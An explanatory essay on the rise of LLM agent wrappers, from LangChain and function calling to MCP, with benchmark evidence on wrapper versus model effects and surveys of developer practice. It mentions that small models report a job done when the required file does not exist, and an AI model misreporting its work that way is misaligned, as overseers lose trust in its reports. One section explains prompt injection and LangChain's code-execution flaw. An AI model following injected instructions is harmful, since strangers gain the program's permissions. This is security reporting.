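The developer's code runs the function and sends the result back to the model. OpenAI had trained new versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to produce function calls, so developers no longer had to explain labels such as "Action:" and "Observation:" in the prompt. They still needed the loop around the model and still had to decide whether to run each call. OpenAI advised them to ask the user before a program sent an email, posted something online or bought anything.

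Training models to call functions was partly a return to AI21's position. Karpas and colleagues had argued that picking out exact arguments needs training, but prompting had seemed to make that unnecessary. AI21 had recommended separate training for each module, whereas the provider now trained the model once for everyone, and the model learned to handle any function a developer could describe.

The first version was not very dependable. In a test that OpenAI published in August 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 produced output that matched a complicated format less than 40% of the time. More training got a newer model to 93%. OpenAI reached 100% only by adding ordinary code that blocks any token that would break the format. Output in the correct format can still contain wrong values, such as an incorrect date in a date field.

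### Ten applications, twenty services

Even with function calling, somebody still had to write the connectors, such as the code behind `get_share_price`, and a connector written for LangChain didn't work in another company's product. If ten applications each want to reach twenty services, and every pair needs its own code, that makes 200 connectors.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to deal with this. A service's owner or a volunteer writes one program, called a server, that can list its tools with their names, descriptions and inputs. Any application that supports the protocol can fetch the list, show it to its model and pass the model's requests to the server. With MCP, ten applications and twenty services need 30 pieces of code. Anthropic published servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and others at launch. OpenAI, its main competitor, adopted the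 protocol in March 2025.

The database server in that first batch could only read data. A March 2025 revision of the specification let servers mark each tool as read-only or destructive, which LangChain's 2022 format had no field for. The marks are only hints, and the specification says applications should not trust them unless they trust the server. Developers can use the marks to make an application ask a person before any destructive call.

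Providers also began to give away the agent loop. OpenAI released its Agents SDK, a small library for building agents, in March 2025, and Google released its Agent Development Kit a month later. By November 2026, nexi.fund listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft as companies with their own agent harnesses. The loop at the centre of LangChain 1.0 is free, and LangChain now charges for services around the agent, such as recording and testing its runs. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent tooling provider LangChain raises $125M at $1.25B valuation* (2025), building an agent with LangChain 1.0 takes as little as ten lines of code.

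### Without LangChain

The loop would have existed even if Chase had never published his side project, LangChain. Friedman's natbot was clicking through live websites in September 2022, before LangChain's first commit, and the ReAct paper, published in October, included its prompts. Auto-GPT, the best-known autonomous agent of spring 2023, called OpenAI's API directly, without LangChain.

Providers were moving toward tool use on their own. Google had already trained LaMDA to use a search engine. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-3 to browse the web in 2021, and in its plugin announcement it credited that work and similar projects at other labs for the browsing feature. LangChain's popularity may have hurried OpenAI along, since thousands of customers were visibly struggling to parse "Action:" lines, but no public evidence settles this. Either way, OpenAI trained models and charged by the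 token, so it had reason enough to make them call functions.

Developers had more need of the libraries' connectors. From late 2022 until MCP caught on in 2025, a developer who wanted to connect a model to many different services had few alternatives to a library that someone else maintained. A single change to LangChain gave developers access to Zapier's 20,000 actions. Without such libraries, many programs from that period, particularly those by people with little experience, would probably have appeared later or not at all. Some of these programs only answered questions about documents, so not all of them count as acting systems.

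A system needs only one or two callable tools to delete rows from a database. For a system that small, wrapper libraries saved a capable programmer perhaps a few days of work in early 2023, and much less after function calling became available that June.

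## Does the ability to act come from the wrapper or the model?

By 2023 anyone could copy a working agent loop in an afternoon. Whether that weakened model providers' control depends on how much the copied code contributes to what an agent can do. If a good wrapper can turn a mediocre model into a capable agent, free code spreads the ability to act and providers can do little about it. But if the wrapper only carries out commands and success depends on the model writing the right ones, providers still decide most of what these systems can do.

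Any acting system needs both parts, but researchers can measure how much its score changes when they replace one and keep the other.

### Changing one part at a time

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) includes a small comparison that helps separate the effects of the wrapper and the model. Two of its four agents ran GPT-4 in different wrappers, so any consistent difference between them comes from the wrapper. One wrapper was as simple as possible, and the other let the model hand subtasks to new agents, including a web browsing agent adapted from Nat Friedman's natbot. A third agent ran an early version of GPT-4 in the second wrapper, so comparing it with the GPT-4 agent in that wrapper isolates the effect of the model. The fourth ran Anthropic's Claude with a differently formatted prompt, so its score mixes both effects.

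A full grid, with every model in every wrapper, is more informative. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, treats each score in such a grid as a sum:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α is the difference between a model's average over all wrappers and μ, and the wrapper effect β is the difference between a wrapper's average over all models and μ. The interaction γ is the part of a pairing's average score that μ, α and β don't account for, for example because a wrapper suits one model better than others. The term ε is the variation between repeated runs of the same pairing. Researchers can then estimate what share of the total variation comes from models, wrappers, their interaction and repeated runs.

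Those shares depend heavily on which models and wrappers are in the grid. Five nearly identical wrappers will give a tiny β even if wrappers matter a great deal in general, and the same is true of models and α.

### Auto-GPT and one question in 245

In spring 2023, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI became famous for running GPT-4 in a loop with little human help. The user typed in a goal. Auto-GPT had the model plan steps and choose among callable tools such as a web search. BabyAGI kept a to-do list, and the model did the top task, added new tasks based on the result, and reordered the list. Both programs seldom finished long tasks.

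In June 2023, Yang, Yue and He complained in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* about the lack of benchmarks for such agents. *GAIA* (2023) supplied one in November, with 466 questions that people find easy but that take several steps. One question is how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. Level 1 questions need at most one tool, Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

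| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Auto-GPT running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins picked by a person | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Auto-GPT's 0.4% on Level 2 is one correct answer out of 245 questions. Over all three levels it answered about 4.7% correctly, compared with 4.2% for GPT-4 with no tools. It was also slower than people, averaging 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question compared with their 6.8.

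Some of this was probably due to the wrapper. GPT-4 did about three times as well overall when a person chose its plugins, so it could use tools once somebody had picked sensible ones. *GAIA* also suggests that Auto-GPT's prompts or settings may have made the model perform worse. But GPT-4 answered no Level 3 questions correctly in any setup. The test did not include BabyAGI.

Scores rose quickly after that. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions in a general-purpose wrapper. Both the models and the wrappers had changed by then, so the rise alone doesn't show which was responsible. The same leaderboard has one clean comparison, in which GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one wrapper and 49.7% in another, a difference of one question.

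### The hundred-line wrapper

SWE-bench Verified, which has a longer record, consists of 500 real problems from Python projects on GitHub. The system edits a project's code, and hidden tests check whether the edit solved the problem. To compare models fairly, the SWE-bench team runs each one in the same minimal wrapper, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the Bash command line.

The team announced mini-SWE-agent in July 2025 as 100 lines of Python. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), based on a reading of the source code, lists a loop, one prompt template, one tool, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives a figure of about 9,000 lines, which presumably counts the whole package rather than just the agent.

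*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collected the published scores. The mini-SWE-agent wrapper solved 52.8% of the 500 problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, and 82.6% with GPT-5.5. OpenHands, a much larger wrapper with a file editor, a web browser and a Python interpreter, solved 77.6% with Opus 4.5, four more problems than mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic reported 80.9% for the same model in its own wrapper.

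Newer models gained less from a bigger wrapper, at least among one company's models on one benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best free wrapper in the survey beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points. The lead was 7.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.8 with Opus 4.5.

The model probably doesn't account for all 24 points of mini-SWE-agent's rise. The Opus 4.5 run used extended thinking, and the same model scored 74.4% on a medium setting. That setting made more difference than switching to OpenHands. According to SWE-bench, scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because version 1 extracted commands from the model's text and version 2 uses function calling. The training data for newer models may also have included the fixes for these old problems.

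Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven coding wrappers totaling roughly four million lines of code, and concluded that the large ones mainly add safety controls, error recovery, cost management and ways to extend the wrapper. None of the eleven runs on LangChain or any other general-purpose agent library.

### When the same model scored much lower

In some cases, the wrapper also mattered a lot. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 23.2% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, an early agent-loop wrapper, and 38.8% in Agentless, a workflow with no agent loop that always finds the faulty code, writes a repair and checks it, in that order. For GPT-4o in 2024, fixed steps worked better than letting the model choose them.

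Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% across six wrappers, but the runs also differed in model version. Guo and colleagues mark the lowest score with 20240620, Anthropic's label for the June 2024 version, whereas the other entries used the October version wherever a version is specified. Without the June run, the range shrinks to 49.0% to 53.6%.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points to larger gaps on a smaller version of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*'s general-purpose wrapper, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. The same general-purpose wrapper lowered GPT-4.1's GAIA score by one question, so it seems to have been adequate for looking things up but bad for repairing code. These results suggest that a poorly suited wrapper can waste most of a strong model's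 ability, not that a wrapper can make a weak model strong.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran the most careful test of wrappers on that benchmark, and published the design and predictions before collecting any data. The test covered five models and 139 questions from Levels 1 and 2, with three attempts at each question. The first wrapper was a plain ReAct loop. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

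The largest gap between the best and worst wrapper was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2. That figure excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, which mostly affected the two more elaborate wrappers. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The true gap may lie between the two, since excluding crashed runs would inflate the score of a wrapper that tends to crash on difficult questions. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points on Level 2 and 4 on Level 1.

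The wrappers also had different tools, which may account for some of the gap. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but ReAct kept its standard one, which had a web browser where the others had a search function and a text editor. A developer who downloads a wrapper gets its tools too, so the gap is real in practice, but any part of it caused by the tools isn't evidence that planners and raters help.

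Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the wrapper failed. On Level 2, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the elaborate wrappers when crashed runs were excluded. This seems at odds with the shrinking gaps on SWE-bench. The results may differ because Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which would leave more planning for a wrapper to organize.

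### Nearly all the variance is somewhere else

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) paired each of three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with each of three wrappers on a harder set of coding tasks. Each pairing attempted all 642 tasks once. Depending on the wrapper, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% to 96.6% of the tasks, Kimi K3 96.0% to 97.7%, and Inkling 84.1% to 91.6%.

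They then divided the variation in whether an attempt succeeded by source. The choice of task accounted for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65%, the wrapper for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and wrapper for 0.36%. The other 65% was variation from one run to another.

So the model mattered about nine times as much as the wrapper, but both numbers are small because all three models were strong. They averaged 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, and models that nearly always succeed can't account for much of the difference between success and failure. If Inkling had solved only 20% of the tasks and nothing else had changed, the model's share would have been over 60%. The 2.65% therefore describes these three models on these tasks and is weak evidence of how much models matter in general. The wrapper's 0.29% has the same weakness, because all three wrappers were competent for coding.

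The wrappers did differ in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a wrapper called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

By contrast, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) compared models that differ widely in ability. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b over more than 25,000 runs in eight areas of science. Its two wrappers, ReAct and function calling, are little more than two formats for the same loop. The models' reasoning ability, estimated from a separate set of questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the wrapper for 1.5%. These are shares of only the variation that the study's statistical model could explain, so they can't be compared directly with the figures from SWE-Bench Pro V2.

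Ríos-García and colleagues also tried an extreme form of outside help by pasting part of an earlier successful run into the model's context. One or two pasted steps were enough to beat the normal score when the task was to build a model that predicts a material's properties. When the task was to identify unknown substances from chemical tests, the help made a difference only if it included nearly the whole solution.

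Sometimes neither the wrapper nor the model has the largest effect on scores. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variation in scores was noise between runs. Of the five settings tested, the amount of information about the task had the largest effect, well ahead of the choice of model.

### Which model is better depends on the wrapper

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used models with a wider range of ability. Among other tests, they ran five models in four wrappers on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with one scored run per task. The table shows their scores converted into the number of tasks solved.

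| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Claude beat GPT-6 Astra by five tasks in OpenHands, which could be luck because each task was run only once. It lost by 19 tasks in Pi, which was almost certainly not luck. This interaction between model and wrapper means that nobody can call Pi a good or bad wrapper without naming the model inside it.

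DeepSeek V4 Pro never solved more than 6 tasks with any wrapper and GPT-6 Astra never solved fewer than 31, so no wrapper came close to making up for the difference between them. Wrappers mattered more on TUA-Bench, a set of general terminal tasks where scores were closer together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 62.6 out of 100 there in its best wrapper, while Claude Opus 5 scored about 58 or 59 in its two worst.

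Li and colleagues read a sample of matched runs to see where the differences came from. The models started 180 of 192 responses to errors without prompting from the wrapper. The wrapper usually determined whether the model got a usable report of an error. Pi's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished, so the model received nothing to react to. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

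These are ordinary bugs and design choices that a developer who notices them can often fix in a few lines of code. No similar fix would close the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-6 Astra.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the largest grid so far, tested 12 models, including some of the strongest available in late 2026, in five wrappers. The 53,100 attempts covered 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits a whole dinner party. The models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, and the wrappers' averages from 42.9% to 45.2%. OpenClaw, which several of the researchers maintain, had the highest wrapper average, but it led Pi by only a hundredth of a point.

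Here too, averages hide some large differences between wrappers. A model called Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding wrapper. Some of what looks like a difference in ability comes from how an agent reports its work. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right place, but only 152 passed, mostly because the others didn't name the files they had relied on. The model GPT-6.1 Sol could clearly choose a restaurant in both OpenAI's Codex wrapper and OpenClaw, but that omission alone caused eight of nine attempts to fail in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw.

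### Small models on a Windows laptop

All of this evidence comes from fairly large models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, tested models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, and models with 12 and 35 billion for comparison. They ran each model on 18 tasks in four wrappers, for a total of 288 runs. The average score was 0.886 in Mingbird, their own free wrapper, and 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 in the other three. The smallest model scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best alternative.

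The small models mostly failed by stopping early. In the three other wrappers, the 2-billion-parameter model scored zero in 31 of 54 runs, and 53 of the 54 ended within two minutes, although the model had at least an hour and a half. Small models also tend to report that a job is done when the required file doesn't exist. Mingbird checks the folder and makes the model continue if the file is missing. When Wang and Huang switched off five of Mingbird's six checks of this kind, the score on a separate set of tasks fell by 0.152.

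The researchers wrote the wrapper, the tasks and the scoring program, so the tests probably favor their wrapper somewhat. They also ran the tests on Windows, while the rival wrappers are designed for large cloud models and Unix-like systems. But Mingbird came first or tied for first in all three parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark by other researchers. Even if the true gap is half as large as measured, it is far wider than the gap between wrappers for most large models. Free code can supply much of what a small model lacks, mainly persistence and checking.

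The evidence that wrappers matter less as models improve is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven wrappers and found that stronger models varied less between wrappers on one measure of success, with a rank correlation of −0.73. On the rate of full marks the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten models. Starace's result for Opus 4.7 is evidence against the idea that wrappers matter less for stronger models.

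### How much better could a free wrapper get?

With a strong model, a free wrapper of about a hundred lines already gets most of the score that a much larger one would. When a provider releases a better model, every loop that can call it improves, even if the loop's developers haven't changed the code. On the hardest tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 4, the choice of model decides whether the system works at all. In that sense the provider still supplies most of the ability to act, though it doesn't control who adds the wrapper.

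The wrapper contributes little partly because of how providers train their models. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use, checking and error recovery as skills that developers increasingly train into the model, whereas earlier systems left them to the surrounding code. None of these experiments includes a current large model without this training, so nobody knows how much a wrapper would have to supply if a provider left it out.

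The experiments also provide little evidence about wrappers written by beginners. mini-SWE-agent is short, but its developers had already built the larger SWE-agent and knew what they could remove. A newcomer's hundred-line wrapper might lack a time limit, as Pi's command line does, and fail some runs as a result.

The best possible wrapper is also unknown, so every score in these studies is only a lower limit on what the model could do. Researchers have started to automate the search for better wrappers. On the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a system that optimizes the wrapper's design. That 18-point gain came without help from the company that trained the model. On the same leaderboard, OpenAI's Codex wrapper went from 49.6% with GPT-5 to 82.2% with GPT-5.5,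 a gain of almost 33 points. Teams submit their own entries with different prompts and budgets, which may account for part of either gain. But if the 18-point figure is roughly right, a better wrapper can raise scores about half as much as several generations of models, and anyone can use it once it is published.

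## Can any developer build a working agent, and do they choose to?

The success of hundred-line wrappers doesn't show that anyone can now build a working agent, or that everyone will. An agent that works in a demonstration, where its maker picks the questions, may fail as a product, where strangers pick them and some of those strangers may be hostile. A developer who could build a reliable agent may still prefer a system that only gives advice.

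Almost anyone who can program can build a demo agent. Riley Goodside needed only a prompt and a Python interpreter in September 2022, and function calling has since removed most of the fiddly parsing. It is harder to judge whether any developer can turn a demo into a working product, and whether developers choose to build agents.

### Stopping, connecting and updating

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what developers struggle with. They collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub that had attracted at least a little outside interest. After discarding duplicates and empty posts, they had 8,710 discussion threads from these projects. They used GPT-4 to summarize the problem in each thread in one sentence and checked 500 of the summaries by hand. They sorted the problems into four groups: the agent's logic, tools,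 performance and software versions.

According to the paper's introduction, 25.6% of the problems concerned task termination, where the agent did not stop when it should have. Tools accounted for 14%, with complaints about rate limits, permission errors and missing software, and over 23% concerned conflicts between software versions.

These shares are rough. The results section of the same paper gives 21.63% for termination, 25.61% for tools and 23.53% for versions. The 25.6% figure appears in both places but for different problems, so somebody probably mixed them up. By either count, stopping, connecting to other services and keeping up with updates make up more than 60% of the problems.

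Wang and colleagues report that in about 8% of cases, agents or tools kept calling one another until a step limit stopped them. LangChain's first MRKL module had no step limit.

The study is good evidence about which parts of building an agent are hard, but almost none about how many developers can do it. Projects that run smoothly generate few complaint threads, and beginners who give up early never publish a project that other people star. The study also leaves out private company code.

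Wang and colleagues' assessment of LangChain depends on the stage of the project. They gathered another 11,910 discussions about ten popular libraries, about half of them on LangChain. They found that LangChain makes it easier for beginners to start, with good documentation, a large community and more than 500 worked examples. More than 78% of developers in the discussions said that LangChain or AutoGen, a Microsoft library for systems of several agents, made prototypes quick to build. But about 42% said that LangChain's layers of code got in the way of complex or unusual requirements. One described having to work through seven layers to make a single change.

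LangChain and AutoGen were also the hardest of the ten to maintain. Updates to LangChain and to the libraries it depends on often broke existing programs. When LangChain moved to a new version of Pydantic, a library that checks data formats, many projects failed to build. Using several libraries together makes conflicts more likely, and 96% of projects in the most-starred quarter did so.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *A Lightweight Modular Framework for Constructing Autonomous Agents*, count more than 800 classes (the building blocks of a Python library) in LangChain and call its learning curve steep. They were promoting their own library, AgentForge, which they say cut development time by 62% compared with LangChain and by 78% compared with calling a model's API directly. Those figures imply that the LangChain version took only about 58% as long as the one without a library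 (0.22 ÷ 0.38), so even by a competitor's numbers, LangChain seems to save time at the start. Wang and colleagues themselves mention a steep learning curve. LangChain could be both quick to start with and hard to learn if beginners copy an example without learning the library beneath it.

### One wrong step in forty

Long tasks are harder for agents than short ones. If each step succeeds with probability p, and no later step repairs a mistake, the chance of finishing a task of n steps correctly is:

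P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes five steps correctly 77% of the time, ten steps 60% of the time and forty steps 13% of the time. At 99% per step, the forty-step figure rises to 67%. Multiplying per-step success rates in this way underestimates agents that notice and fix their errors, and overestimates agents whose early mistakes make later steps harder. It still explains why a three-step demonstration is a poor guide to how reliably a thirty-step product will work.

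A developer can raise p without changing the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, December 2024) describes the company's agent for SWE-bench. The model kept getting file paths wrong after it moved to a different folder, because the tool accepted paths relative to the current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. Its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

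The fix is trivial, but someone has to read the logs, see the pattern and guess the cause. Developers who download an agent loop still have to do this work, since every product has its own tools, which confuse models in different ways. Reliability therefore spreads more slowly than code, though better models reduce the number of such fixes a developer needs.

### Running what the model writes

A language model can also be misled deliberately, because it receives its instructions and its data as one stretch of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. If the data includes a web page, an email or a customer's message, whoever wrote that text can put instructions in it, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If a program only prints the model's reply, the result is a bad answer, but if it runs the reply as code or as a database command, a stranger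 may be able to do anything that the program has permission to do.

LangChain's calculator had this weakness because its language model turned each question into Python code, which the library then ran. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, reports that an attacker could use prompt injection to run arbitrary code in LangChain versions through 0.0.131. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, though as of February 2025 it listed no known exploitation.

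A system meant as a tool AI could still act, as with Simon Willison's short script, whose calculator also ran Python. Neither the company that trained the model nor the developer had chosen that. The usual protections are to accept only arithmetic, to run code on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable, or to have a person approve each command, all of which take more effort than keeping the default.

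Similar problems persist in much newer versions. NVD's *CVE-2026-55443 Detail*, a June 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes several LangChain components that were supposed to keep a program inside one folder but did not always do so. An outsider could exploit this by influencing the file locations a component received, including through a model acting on untrusted text. LangChain fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9. The flaw could expose private files but not change them. A read-only agent is therefore safer than one that can write, but it can still leak whatever it can read.

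Flaws in popular libraries spread widely. In March, The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported on three other flaws in LangChain and LangGraph, by then patched, that could expose files, passwords and conversation histories. LangChain had more than 52 million downloads in the previous week. Cyera, a security company whose researcher described the flaws, noted that hundreds of other libraries build on LangChain and inherit its flaws. Days before the report, attackers had begun exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a separate product for building AI applications, within 20 hours of its disclosure.

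One advantage of a shared library over a hand-written script is that experts look for its flaws and one repair reaches everybody who updates. But updating is one of the hardest things for developers. If almost a quarter of their problems come from version conflicts, some will put off an update that might break their program, even when it contains a security fix.

### The person as the slowest part

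Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives reasons to expect that a developer who gets past these obstacles will build an agent or lose customers to someone who does.

Part of the argument is about speed. By Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the parts left unchanged. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision a trading program makes. A faster program can therefore at most double the speed of trading, which is ruinous in a business where microseconds count. As AI improves, the person takes up a growing share of the remaining time, so there is more to gain by removing them.

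Keeping a person in the process may not improve the decisions either. Branwen describes advanced chess, in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, according to the essay, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

Branwen also argues that a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and what to look up next should get better answers than one that passively processes whatever it receives. Branwen's short proof is that an agent can always decline to act and merely report, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

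Branwen's point about intelligence doesn't tell us much about who should carry out the final step. Even a tool AI, as Holden Karnofsky defined it, may choose where to look. A ReAct agent that searches Wikipedia five times gets the benefit Branwen describes and still leaves its user to decide what to do with the answer. The case for letting a system delete the rows or send the payment rests mostly on speed, cost and the fact that people want things done. In Branwen's example, people who use Google Maps want to reach their destination, not just get directions.

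Branwen expects users to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption. These exceptions make the argument hard to refute by counting how many agents people use in a given year. It still predicts that people will drop out of the process where agents are reliable enough and waiting for a person is expensive.

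### A routing system is a workflow

To test this against what developers do, we need to know what they mean by "agent". Willison commented on Anthropic's *Building effective agents* in his blog post of the same title, where he complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He praised Anthropic for defining it.

Anthropic divides what it calls "agentic systems" into workflows, which follow steps a programmer fixed in advance, and agents, in which the model directs the process.

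Anthropic classifies routing as a workflow. A model or an ordinary classifier sorts each input into a category, and code sends it to a prompt or program made for that category. A customer service system might separate refund requests from technical questions. By this definition, AI21's MRKL was a workflow whenever a question needed just one module, even though its router was a neural network. LangChain's imitation of MRKL was an agent because it let the model choose each step.

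The other workflows on the list include chains of prompts with a check between steps, parallel model calls that vote on an answer, and pairs of calls in which one criticizes the other's draft. The boundary between workflows and agents is not sharp, because Anthropic's list also includes a setup in which a central model divides a task among other model calls, even though the programmer can't predict what the parts will be.

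Anthropic's distinction also differs from Karnofsky's. It depends on whether code or the model picks the next step, while Karnofsky's depends on whether the system carries out its conclusion or shows it to a person. A ReAct loop that searches Wikipedia is therefore an agent by Anthropic's definition but a tool by Karnofsky's. If a program routes refund requests and pays the small ones automatically, Anthropic would call it a workflow and Karnofsky would call it an agent. A company that uses only workflows may still let its software take many actions without a person's approval.

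Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest thing that works, often a single model call with some retrieved documents and examples. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warned that agents cost more and can compound their errors. It also suggested trying a model's API directly before using a library, because libraries can hide the prompts and replies developers need to see. This advice went somewhat against Anthropic's interest, since it sells model use by the token and would earn more from long agent runs.

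### Ten steps, then a person

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked developers what they had built, surveying 306 practitioners and interviewing 20 teams between April and November 2025. Most of their survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in use or in a final trial. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies and is sometimes below 30.

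They report that 68% of these systems run fewer than ten steps before a person has to step in (the paper's summary has "at most 10"), and 47% run fewer than five. Sixty people answered this question. If each step works 95% of the time, the earlier formula gives a 77% chance of an error-free run at five steps, compared with 13% at forty. Interviewed teams attributed their limits to the difficulty of the problem, unpredictable planning and delay.

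The interviews support this. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had fixed the main sequence of steps in advance. For example, one system that prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic tests.

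Many teams also limited what a system could change. Six gave it read-only access. One of these systems investigates failures in a company's computer services, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. This is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, though its developers call it an agent. Three other teams ran their agents in isolated copies of the real environment. One of these agents converts old code there and merges the result only after software has checked it. No person needs to read the code first, so this is much closer to a system that acts on its own.

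These teams chose less autonomy for the reason Branwen's exception allows. Of 29 respondents who ranked five kinds of difficulty, 11 put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations give up some capability in exchange for control.

Speed also mattered less than in Branwen's trading example. Of the people who answered, 66% could accept a response time of minutes or longer. Suppose a nurse needs an hour to prepare an insurance request, and a system prepares it in five minutes and the nurse checks it in another five. The work is now six times as fast. Removing the nurse would make it twelve times as fast, the same factor of two as in the trading example, so the pressure Branwen describes is still there. But saving the first 50 minutes matters far more than saving the last five, and those last five minutes protect against a wrongly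 refused treatment. That balance will shift if errors become so rare that checking seems pointless.

Of the survey respondents who had compared their system with an alternative, such as ordinary software or people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. Only 39% had made such a comparison, so the percentage may rest on about a dozen people. The result also supports Branwen less directly than it seems to, and this is the more important limit, because Pan and colleagues count a system with fixed steps and a human check as an agent. The respondents preferred AI to no AI, but they were not choosing between a system that acts alone and one that advises.

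The sample favours agents in another way, because it includes only people who had deployed one and leaves out teams that considered an agent but settled for a search box. The interviewed teams are mostly in the Americas, and Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks. They ask readers to treat the findings as evidence of how developers think, not as precise measurements of the whole industry. Models have improved since the study ended in November 2025, so a limit of ten steps that made sense then may already be too strict.

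### Who still uses a library?

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 had written their own wrapper around direct calls to a model's API. Two used LangChain or LangGraph, and one used DSPy, a library that can write and tune prompts automatically. The teams said that the core loop was simple to write and that outside libraries fit poorly with their company's systems. In some cases, they said, security policy banned those libraries. Two teams had started with a library such as CrewAI, which coordinates several agents, and replaced it before release.

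In the survey, by contrast, 61% of those who answered used a library, and LangChain and LangGraph led at 25%. Fewer than 30 people answered that question, so the percentages could be off by 15 points or more. The two groups also differ. Fifteen of the interviewed teams worked at late-stage or mature companies, which have engineers to spare, while survey respondents came partly from an online course, a meetup and social media. Developers at smaller or newer projects may be at the stage where a library helps most. This fits Max Woolf's and Octomind's reports of outgrowing LangChain.

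The interviews also contradict AI21's early view that a dependable system needs training. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as the provider supplied them. Teams found that training models themselves took a lot of work, which they had to repeat whenever the provider released a better model. New models could also cause problems for existing prompts. One team kept running old models alongside new ones because its prompts and tests fitted how the old models behaved.

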